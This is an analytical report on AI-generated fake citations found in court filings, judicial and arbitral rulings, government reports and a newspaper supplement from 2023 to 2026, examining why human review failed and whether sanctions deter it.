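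Local counsel had much the same role as LoDuca, who was also involved because the brief's author could not file in that court. Treating them differently is sensible because LoDuca went on to mislead the judge. But a lawyer who receives a brief minutes before the deadline has no time to look up the cited cases, and everyone involved knows this. Court rules require a lawyer to sign the brief and take responsibility for it, but the lawyers' own timetable makes the review nominal. Sparing local counsel is humane, but it gives other firms little reason to send their drafts earlier.

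| Order | Lawyers held responsible | Who first noticed | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | LoDuca, who signed, and Schwartz, who wrote the filing | The opposing lawyers | $5,000, shared with the firm |
| *Lacey*, 2025 | Lawyers at both firms, collectively | The special master | Briefs rejected and $31,100 from the firms |
| *Johnson*, 2025 | Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford | The opposing lawyers | Removal from the case and referral to the bar |
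| Delaware, 2026 | Two lawyers and local counsel | The court | $3,000 sanctions for two lawyers, none for local counsel |

In all four cases, the first person to notice was outside the team that filed the paper. This is partly selection, since errors caught before filing stay out of the public record here too. But it also means opponents and judges are doing work that Rule 11 assigns to the signer. In *Lacey*, both sides filed at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no chance to challenge the brief before Wilner read it. He wrote that he had almost included the false material in an order.

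### Whether penalties have changed behaviour

Lawyers accounted for more US entries in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025. When the *Mata* story broke, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had expected it to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts the federal total for the first quarter of 2026 at more than 220, including people without lawyers.

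Penalties rose during this time. Bloomberg Law reports that a New York judge described the usual range in April 2025 as $1,500 to $5,000. By December a court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and a firm and one of its partners in Illinois had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Manasco wrote in *Johnson* that if fines worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite", so she did not impose one.

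Her argument is less conclusive than it sounds. A deterrent can work even while offences rise, if opportunities to offend grow faster than people become careful. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now draft with AI, so nobody can calculate what share contain invented citations.

Opportunities for invented citations to reach courts have probably grown. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, a March 2026 working paper by Shah and Levy found that people representing themselves have brought more federal cases since generative AI appeared, and file more papers in each. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. The share that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with one from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1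 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew on more obscure cases, which take longer to verify.

The effect on a whole brief can be large. Suppose a model writes a brief with 27 citations, as many as in *Lacey*, and each has the same independent chance of being false. The best 2024 model would produce at least one false citation in about 28% of such briefs, and GPT-5.1 in about 84%. If lawyers had switched from the first model to the second and checked as carelessly as before, the number of defective filings would have tripled. This is an illustration, because many lawyers use specialised research tools and the experiment does not cover models released in 2026. It does show that cases can rise without lawyers checking less.

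Detection has probably also improved. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Bloomberg Law notes that opponents have learned to ask for compensation for the time they spend exposing fake cases. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, and people send him decisions he might otherwise have missed.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids some of these difficulties, because better detection should affect both groups. Lawyers also have more to lose, since they can lose their licences, while few people who represent themselves have to pay anything. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the US who received monetary sanctions. If penalties were a strong deterrent, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen sharply.

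Lawyers' share of these cases has barely fallen. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 US cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people representing themselves up to October 2025, which puts the lawyers' share at 42%. In Langham's figures for 2026, it was 39%. This comparison is a crude test of whether sanctions deter lawyers, because AI use may have grown at different rates in the two groups. The result is compatible with a modest deterrent effect or none, but a strong effect seems unlikely.

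One likely reason is that punishment is uncertain even for people who get caught. Langham's figures show monetary sanctions in 19% of US entries from 2025 and 9% of those from 2026. Some 2026 cases had not finished, so the true fall is probably smaller, but fines show no sign of becoming more certain. Courts also disagree about what deserves a fine. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of faulty citations.

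Judges also tend to reward honesty after an error is discovered. Castel and Wilner both did, and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes two appeal courts saying that lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. This makes sense for a court that needs the truth quickly, but it also means that a lawyer who never checks citations can expect fairly mild treatment after a prompt apology. *Johnson* is the important exception, since Reeves's admission did not earn him leniency.

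A sanction in one court can later keep a lawyer out of another. AEI describes a Massachusetts judge who, in May 2026, refused to let the Florida lawyer T. Michael Morgan appear in a case because a federal court in Wyoming had sanctioned him the year before. He had allowed his firm to file motions that cited eight invented cases. For a lawyer who works across the country, such exclusion may well do more harm than a fine.

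But heavier penalties can influence only lawyers who realise they are taking a risk. Copeland and Reeves knew that AI output needed checking, so the fear of harsher punishment might have changed what they did. Vahedy and Keech didn't know that any AI was involved. Schwartz says that, at least at first, he did not believe ChatGPT could make up a case. For lawyers who don't see the risk, a routine that catches errors from any source would help more than a larger fine.

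Some states are making the duty more specific. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Demir describes similar proposals in Texas and California. A specific certificate improves on Rule 11 because the signer can no longer claim to have assumed that a vague "final check" included the citations. But a lawyer who signs filings without reading them can still sign this certificate. Naming the person who opened each case would be more useful, since asking who had done so in *Lacey* would have exposed the gap before filing.

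An audit of randomly chosen filings from each year would show whether lawyers are becoming more careful. Software could screen the filings first. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal texts, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so people would have to confirm each warning, as ICLR's chairs did with conference papers. Until someone does such an audit, the evidence supports Manasco's view that penalties have not stopped the problem, but it cannot show how many more cases there would have been without them.

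## Judges and arbitrators who signed decisions with invented citations

The special master in *Lacey* nearly put invented cases into one of his orders. Other judges and arbitrators have issued decisions with invented citations. In early May 2026, only three of the 50 latest entries in Charlotin's database involved a judge or arbitrator. But the true share may be higher, because an invented case in a ruling is usually discovered only if somebody objects or appeals.

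### Two federal judges whose staff used chatbots

In the summer of 2025, two US district judges withdrew error-filled rulings. Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both whether AI was involved, and they replied that October. The committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and fake quotes attributed to defendants.

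In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case involving CorMedix. Neals (2025) writes that the intern did this without permission and told nobody. This violated the law school's policy and the judge's ban on generative AI, which he had communicated only verbally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a software check of the citations, which his clerks then verify. The opinion issued on 30 June was an early draft that had not been through this review. Defence lawyers pointed out the mistakes on 22 July.

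In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Judge Wingate (2025) gives almost the same explanation as Neals. Somebody posted an early draft on 20 July before the usual reviews and citation check. He calls this "a lapse in human oversight". According to The Washington Times (2025), his office had no rules on generative AI.

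Neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft got a judge's signature, though The Washington Times also reports that both judges signed the rulings. Both letters make it sound as if a good review process existed and the wrong document went out by accident. A judge who signed a draft without noticing that it had skipped that process gave it only a nominal review himself, and if staff added the signature, the judge may not have reviewed the draft at all.

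Neals has put his ban in writing and says he has strengthened his review process, without giving details. The written ban may not achieve much, since the intern had already ignored a verbal ban and a law school policy. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff attach a copy of each cited case, printed from Westlaw. The printouts are a good remedy because Westlaw has no copy of an invented case and the judge can easily see when one is missing, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the cases.

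Wingate's chambers had also failed to correct the original order properly. The state's lawyers reported errors on 22 July 2025, and the court posted a replacement the next day. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), a federal appeals court concluded in October 2026 that the first version listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed to the state law four phrases that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who "may not even exist". It also found that the replacement still cited a nonexistent appeals court decision, which Mississippi Today had publicly questioned in July 2025.

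When the chambers issued the replacement, they had good reason to distrust the whole document, yet nobody looked up all the cases. The lawyers in *Lacey* made the same mistake when they replaced only the two citations the special master had named. In a letter written three months later, Wingate discussed the errors in the withdrawn version but did not mention the remaining fake case.

The appeals court called the errors "extraordinarily grave", cancelled the injunction that Wingate had later issued against the law, and sent the case to a different judge. It did not sanction him. The invented material may not have been the only reason for the change of judge, since the majority also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent.

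### How invented cases got into a ruling on a murder conviction

A Georgia court denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the state Supreme Court's opinion, describes how false citations got into that ruling.

Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the briefs opposing the request and a proposed order, which is a ruling that a lawyer writes for the judge to sign. She did not verify the cases cited in the briefs or the proposed order. On 12 September 2025 the trial court issued an order that she had largely prepared. Both the prosecution's briefing and the court's order cited *Bryant v. State*, which appears not to exist, and *Hamm v. State*, a real case that does not support the point for which Leslie cited it. Comparing the two documents would not have exposed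 these errors, because both came from the same unchecked source.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson questioned Leslie about the fake citations at oral argument in March 2026. She replied that she did not believe they were in the version of the proposed order she submitted, and that the order had been revised. The justices pointed out that the same cases were also in the prosecution's briefs. Nine days later, she admitted in an affidavit that she had not verified the AI's citations before putting them in the briefs or the proposed order.

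The justices had found nine citations in the trial court's order that did not exist or did not support the point. Leslie identified 12 more in her briefs to the trial court. She also withdrew nine authorities from the brief she had filed in the Supreme Court.

The court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal training, and admonished the district attorney's office. It also vacated the order denying a new trial and barred both sides' lawyers from drafting its replacement. Her office had already suspended her and filed a complaint with the state bar, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). The justices did not penalise the trial judge and only encouraged trial courts in general to review proposed orders carefully, since a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

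Georgia's trial judges had been warned about ten weeks before the order in Payne's case. On 30 June 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) vacated a divorce court's order because it relied on cases that did not exist. *Georgia court confronts lawyer's apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) explains that the husband's lawyer had cited fictitious cases and that two of them ended up in the order. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. This saves time, but the judge's ruling may then include errors that the winning lawyer did not check for.

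In June 2026 the same appeals court criticised another order drafted by a lawyer, in an employment dispute with a school district. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court, which found it "regrettable that the trial court failed to identify any of these errors". The errors included at least one invented case, misquotations and a failure to follow binding Georgia precedent. A judge who knew the relevant law could have spotted some of these problems without looking up the citations.

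### Invented authorities that no lawyer had supplied

In Quebec, an arbitrator seems to have produced the invented authorities himself. Michel Jeanniot had to decide whether a care provider could claim about C$1.2 million from the public health system. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the provider had given notice too late. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* lists three nonexistent court cases, a fake academic article and a nonexistent arbitral award in his analysis. The only real authority, a labour tribunal decision, did not support his point.

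Sheehan (2026), in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, annulled the award in April 2026 on procedural grounds. As a Quebec Superior Court judge, he could not annul it merely because the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had got the law wrong, and he rejected the argument that the notice deadline was contrary to public policy. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to his own reasoning. Since every citation supporting the analysis was invented or irrelevant, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up reviewing the result.

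The citations alone don't quite prove this. Jeanniot could have decided for himself that the claim was late and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. But Sheehan makes a good point that writing reasons is itself a check. Decision-makers often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. If a chatbot writes the justification, they lose that opportunity even if they made the first decision themselves.

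Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award for AI-generated reasoning. Sheehan did not ban AI and left open the possibility of an award surviving if the AI use was minor or the issue was less important.

In August 2024, a Mumbai tribunal that handles company insolvencies admitted a bank's case against Essel Infraprojects, relying on six supposed precedents. An appellate tribunal upheld the order in September 2025 and repeated all six in its own ruling. One of the company's suspended directors appealed to India's Supreme Court, where her lawyer said the precedents were fake and probably AI-generated. The judges looked up all six, and *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) reports that three of the citations did not exist. Two others were correct, but the cases did not contain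 the quoted paragraphs. The sixth had the wrong case name and another nonexistent paragraph.

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the case back to the first tribunal, without deciding who should win. The court treated the material as AI-generated, though it mentioned no admission from the tribunal. It insisted on "a human in the loop at every stage" of adjudication. Human involvement would not have been enough here, because members of two tribunals had signed rulings that cited the fake precedents.

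The Indian court's rule is much stricter than Sheehan's because any fake AI-generated precedent invalidates a decision, whether or not it affected the outcome. The rule gives the losing side a strong reason to look up the citations, but it can also cause long delays. The insolvency case had to start over almost two years after the original order, though nobody had established that the order was wrong.

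### When each reviewer relies on an earlier signature

The Indian judges observe that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" to cite real precedents, and that verifying every one would be a hardship. This is a fair defence of courts in general, but it does not explain the Mumbai case. The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal had trusted another tribunal. The Supreme Court asked the Bar Council of India for new guidance on lawyers who submit fake precedents, although such guidance would not have prevented this error.

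The mistake is similar in Mumbai and in the Georgia cases. Somebody signs a document without checking the citations, and the next reviewer treats that signature as proof of a check, so a document can carry two signatures when nobody has checked it. The person drafting a document may also expect a later reader to catch any mistakes. Some of this trust is unavoidable, because courts would decide far fewer cases if judges repeated all of the lawyers' research. But AI makes it easy to produce a polished, fully referenced draft without doing the research, so a draft's appearance is no longer much evidence that anyone did it.

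Two Georgia justices defended this kind of trust when they objected to admonishing the elected district attorney, whose name appeared on Leslie's briefs. In their dissent, included in the opinion by Land, they argued that she "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley takes a harder line about judges, arguing that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague. The dissent seems right that a manager cannot redo everyone's work. But if the district attorney did not check the brief, her name on it is not evidence of a second review, and a judge should not treat it as evidence.

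Some Georgia judges have responded by asking for another signature. In July 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) introduced a certification requirement for briefs and proposed orders. Ellerbe's order of the same title (2026) introduced a similar requirement in another division of the same court. Like Florida's new rule, these orders do not add a reviewer. The instruction in Payne's case is more demanding. It bars both sides from drafting the new order, so somebody else has to work through the law.

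### Why an opponent has a reason to look

| Decision | Source of the false material | Who caught it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion | An intern | Defence lawyers | 22 days |
| Wingate's first order | A law clerk | The state's lawyers | 2 days |
| Order in Payne's case | A prosecutor | The state's Supreme Court | 6 months |
| Quebec award | The arbitrator | The losing side's lawyers | Up to 3 months |
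| Mumbai order | The tribunal | The losing side's lawyer | More than a year |

In four of these five cases, a lawyer for one of the parties found the problem. These cases can't show how often invented citations are caught, but the pattern fits the incentives. A losing party benefits from finding errors in a decision, while a colleague reading the draft usually hopes it is ready to sign. The incentive was especially strong in Quebec, where the court could not review whether the arbitrator had applied the law correctly. Gluckstein's *An algorithm is not an arbitrator* reports that the losing side's lawyers looked up his sources and repeatedly failed to find them.

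Opponents also know the case. Mississippi's lawyers could see without any legal research that the order listed plaintiffs who were not in the lawsuit. Opponents may also recover their costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations. Berman mentions an earlier case in which a litigant who stayed silent forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional cases.

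However, the winning side has little reason to expose a flaw in a ruling that favours it. In Quebec, the health authority defended the award, arguing that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that the citations were invented. Even the losing side can miss the problem. In the Mumbai case, the Supreme Court of India's summary of the first appeal mentions only arguments about the company's debts and guarantees. The opinion in *Payne* mentions no objection by Payne's lawyers to the fake cases, although she was facing life in prison. The justices complained that they had spent significant time and resources uncovering the misconduct themselves.

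Judges sometimes catch errors before ruling. The Supreme Court of India describes an English case in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had invented. The supervising partners missed it, but the High Court questioned it. But a judge has less to gain than the opposing party from finding such an error, and usually has many other cases waiting.

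Review by an opponent is also weaker if the opponent is just as careless. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers in June 2026 after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue their case. Each side still had a reason to check the other's citations, but the judge had to deal with the problem.

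## Government reports and newspapers that published invented sources

In four prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders found invented sources in government reports and newspapers only after publication. The losing side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up the citations in a ruling, and usually a lawyer to do it, but nobody has that job for a government report or a newspaper supplement.

### Deloitte's report for an Australian department

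In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind automated penalties for people on income support. The final report of the A$440,000 project was dated 4 July 2025. Six of its footnotes credited Lisa Burton Crawford with a book about the welfare agency Centrelink that she never wrote. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). The *Australian Financial Review* sent questions to the department and to Deloitte on 22 August.

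Deloitte's project team, the partner in charge and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations should all have checked the report before it went online. The department's *Documents Released Under FOI*, a file of emails and letters, shows that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", nine about broken web links and three about page numbers. Somebody had evidently checked the footnotes with some care. But the Crawford book and the other works that later proved untraceable had no links, so checking links could not expose them.

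Deloitte explained its part in a letter dated 2 September, which is in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. All of them had been trained to check AI output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that they had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

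That would be a partial review, but six weeks later Deloitte (2025) gave a less flattering account. Its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if staff glanced over the citations and nobody senior looked at them afterwards. Deloitte did not say in either letter who had read what. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), in the *Australian Financial Review*, adds that the department's secretary believed the firm had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the partner responsible was "retiring".

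Deloitte also wrongly told the Finance Department that its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause of the errors. In a second file from the employment department, *Documents released under FOI*, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw replies that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that AI was to blame. Deloitte withdrew its statement on 12 September, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. It also repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee.

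After Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted a new version of the report on 3 October. On its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, and a rewritten reference list. The department replaced the report again in February 2026, with further corrections.

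By then the department's staff had looked up every reference. In *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, Karp (2025) reports that they flagged 59 potential errors in a "quick review", some of them trivial, such as a misspelt name. The staff objected to the wrong number on an ombudsman's report in three footnotes but not in two others. They also noticed that an accounting article had its authors' names wrong, but didn't mention that its title was wrong too.

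### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The White House released this report on childhood disease on 22 May 2025 and called it a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for action, according to The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025). It came from a 14-member commission that included Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, as AllSides' *Trump administration 'MAHA' health report cited nonexistent studies* (2025) notes.

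A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist. Its reporters had spent five days going through all 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s Make America Healthy Again Report Cites Fake Studies*. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, told them she had not written it.

According to iAfrica, *The Washington Post* then found that at least 37 citations appeared more than once and that several web addresses contained "oaicite", a leftover citation code associated with OpenAI. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* says officials later removed the codes.

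It is hard to say which review layer failed. According to The Week's *White House tackles fake citations in MAHA report*, Kennedy refused to say who wrote the report, which took little more than three months to produce. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads can't be expected to look up 522 references themselves, but their agencies employ many scientists who could have. It is unclear whether anyone asked them.

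White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether anyone had used AI, according to *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025). That explains very little, because formatting errors don't produce references to studies that don't exist.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft national AI policy had the most formal approval of the four documents. Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the communications department published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). ITWeb (2026) reports that the news outlet News24 then discovered that several of the cited academic journals were fictitious. According to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI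 policy* (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were invented.

The department's internal review confirmed the problem, and minister Solly Malatsi announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing the draft. In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he says the "most plausible explanation" is that somebody included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them. The wording suggests the review had not yet established who added the citations or who should have checked them. According to Bulletin's *Minister Malatsi withdraws AI policy over fake references scandal*, he also promised "consequence management", which usually means disciplinary action.

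Malatsi rightly accepted that his department had failed. Cabinet ministers decide whether they want a policy and have little reason to check its references. Still, two Cabinet approvals could easily make a document look more thoroughly checked than it was. Public comment worked better, since the errors emerged while the policy was still a draft.

### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a special section called "Heat Index". Its summer reading list recommended *Tidewater* and *The Last Algorithm*, nonexistent books that it attributed to the real novelists Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Fortune (2025) reports that more than half the titles on the list were fake. The section came from King Features, which the publisher Hearst owns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which had also printed the section, reports that a "handful" of papers used it. The Inquirer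 also reports that an article on hammocks in the section apparently cited fictitious or unverifiable journal references.

The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research without checking the results. He told 404 Media that he couldn't believe he had missed something "so obvious" (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, 2025). King Features fired him. It is unclear whether an editor there read the list before the company supplied it.

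Victor Lim, a vice president of Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, said that no one at the paper had reviewed the section and that historically it had not reviewed inserts from King Features, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. His main reason, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the material was "coming from a newspaper publisher". "Nominal review" would be the wrong description, because the paper had not made anyone responsible for reviewing the section.

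A fifth of the paper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The cuts may have made the paper less likely to notice the problem, but they can't be the main cause, because the paper did not review these inserts before the cuts either. Readers had no way of knowing that. Melissa Bell, the owner's chief executive, said it was "equally unacceptable" that the paper had not told them the section came from outside its newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*.

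| Document | Who could have checked it | What is known about the check | Who exposed the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | The project team, the partner and the department | Deloitte admits it did not follow its review process; the department tested web links | An academic |
| US health report | The unnamed authors and the commission | Almost nothing | NOTUS reporters |
| South African policy | The communications department and Cabinet | The department did not properly verify the citations | News24 |
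| Reading list | The writer, King Features and the newspapers | The writer did not check, and the *Sun-Times* did not review the section | 404 Media and social media users |

### Responsibility for bought-in work

The *Sun-Times* trusted an established publisher instead of reading what it bought. Australia's employment department had better reasons to rely on its supplier. It was paying for expertise, and it wanted an independent review of its own system, which officials would have compromised by rewriting the findings. But looking up a reference takes little expertise and doesn't interfere with the findings. The department's staff showed they could do it when they audited the report in August.

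As in *Lacey*, each side could easily assume that the other had checked. Rishniw wrote that her department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte. Deloitte had sent the report to the department, whose staff commented on the footnotes but did not question whether the sources existed, which a busy project team could have taken as reassurance.

People on income support had the most at stake, because they could lose money if Deloitte's advice was wrong, but they had no part in this arrangement. In Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion to the final report, the firm accepts "no duty of care" to anyone except the Australian Government.

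Suppliers bore most of the penalties after the errors were discovered. That is fair, but it does nothing to make the next buyer check. HRD reports that some Australian agencies now put AI transparency clauses in their contracts. With such a clause, the buyer knows to look for chatbot errors only if the supplier's staff disclose that they used a chatbot. A contract that required a copy of every cited source, like the printouts Judge Wingate now requires, would be more useful.

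### Whether the errors affected the conclusions

Deloitte and the White House argued that their conclusions still stood. Leavitt said the problems did not "negate the substance" of the health report, according to AFP's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*. Deloitte told the employment department on 22 August its errors "in no way impact or affect the substantive content".

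This defence is credible for the findings about the software. Much of Deloitte's work consisted of analysing computer code, and an invented law book doesn't change what the code does. The report's footnotes also cite interviews and internal documents. The defence is much less credible for the legal arguments and the recommendations that cited academic work.

One reason to doubt Deloitte's answer is how quickly it came. The department forwarded the newspaper's questions at 1.41 pm. By 4.24 pm Deloitte had drafted a press statement claiming, "The content of each article referenced is accurate", although some of the works did not exist. That evening it sent its formal assurance that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list.

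Five days later the newspaper reported that a quotation attributed to a judge in *Amato*, a leading case on unlawful welfare debts, was also invented. Deloitte had cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Deloitte had vouched for the rest of the text before finding out whether it was sound, and it then had to revise its summary of the case in the body of the report.

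The replacement references help test Deloitte's explanation, which was that its staff had given the AI tools a complete source list and draft citations to finish and format. If that fully explained the errors, each false reference should be a garbled version of a real source. One was a garbled reference to an article by Terry Carney, with the correct journal, year and issue. Only the title and page details needed changing.

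The Crawford book does not fit this explanation. Deloitte had cited it six times with specific page numbers, then proposed replacing all six citations with the same chapter, co-written by Crawford, without page numbers. It also proposed replacing a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system with one she had written about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Somebody seems to have searched for real works to support claims already in the text. Rudge reached a similar conclusion from the revised report, in which, as HRD quotes him, five or more new references sometimes replaced one fake.

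Deloitte had even cited the Crawford book in the *Statement of Assurance* as an example of the literature it had reviewed. This falsely described how the firm had reached its findings, whether or not they were sound.

The defence is weaker still for the US health report, which also misdescribed real studies. Fortune (2025) quotes a researcher who objected that her review had compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo, and had not covered psychotherapy. Another, Mariana Figueiro, said that her study of screen time and sleep had involved college students, not children. That is a substantive error in a report about children's health.

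The White House replaced all seven invented studies that NOTUS identified, five of them with completely different references. EHN's *White House quietly updates MAHA report that included non-existent study citations* notes that it was unclear whether the new sources supported the claims. If officials can replace a study with an unrelated one and leave the claim unchanged, the study probably had little to do with why they believed the claim.

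Malatsi rejected this kind of defence, saying the invented sources were "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the credibility of the whole policy. He could start again more easily because his policy was only a draft, but his approach is better than letting the body that made the mistakes decide whether they mattered. Deloitte called its second review independent, although its own chief risk officer directed it. An outside reviewer could have traced each recommendation to evidence the firm held before the newspaper contacted it.

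### Why the lack of other cases is weak evidence

Retraction Watch tracks withdrawn papers and Charlotin tracks court cases, but no comparable public index lists government reports, consultants' advice or newspaper supplements that contained invented sources.

There is also no standard register of corrections. The Australian department dated each replacement of Deloitte's report. According to The BMJ, the White House marked its changes at first, then kept making changes without recording them. As with stealth corrections in journals, a reader who downloads the corrected version may see no sign of the original errors.

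Political opponents take an interest once a story breaks. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) describes how one of the party's senators questioned officials about the refund and the Finance Department admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media. But it is not the job of a senator's staff to check the footnotes in every report, and there is usually no judge to demand sworn explanations. The Deloitte case is unusually well documented because Australia's freedom of information law and Senate hearings made the letters public.

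All four documents were also unusually likely to attract attention because of their subjects: a contested welfare system, a famous health secretary, AI policy and two bestselling novelists. A consultant's report on drainage could contain just as many invented sources without any journalist reading it.

The Australian Finance Department wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, and in October 2025 it asked the firm whether similar errors might "remain undetected elsewhere". By December Deloitte faced a similar controversy over a report for a Canadian provincial government. A department or newspaper with no known case may have careful staff, or its readers may never have looked up its sources. Checking a random sample of reports, as NOTUS did with a single report in five days, would be a far better way to find out.

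## How often was the human review only nominal?

Checking a random sample of reports would show what share contain invented sources, but not what share of reviewers failed to check, which can be far larger. Suppose 1,000 authors each submit a paper without checking any references, and ten of them used a chatbot that invented one. Only 1% of the papers would contain a leaked artifact, even though every author's review was nominal.

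The pass-through rate is another measure. Suppose one of a paper's 50 references is invented, and a referee opens only five of the real ones. The only defect got past the referee, so the pass-through rate is 100%, even though the referee did some checking.

For journals, the audits give the share of papers affected (about 1.6%) and the pass-through rate for invented citations in accepted bioRxiv preprints (about 85%). Neither figure is the share of people who did not check, but a simple model can relate the first figure to the share of authors who did not.

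### A model of unchecked citations

In the model, an invented citation gets into a paper when an author takes citations from an AI tool, at least one of them does not exist, and the author doesn't check. Let u be the share of papers whose authors use AI-supplied citations, n the number of such citations in each paper, h the chance that any one of them does not exist, and c the share of these authors who check. The chance that all n citations are real is (1 − h)^n, so the share of papers affected is:

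u × (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − h)^n)

Naddaf and Quill found 65 affected publications among about 4,000, or 1.6%. For illustration, we assume that u is 20% and n is 10, though neither value was measured.

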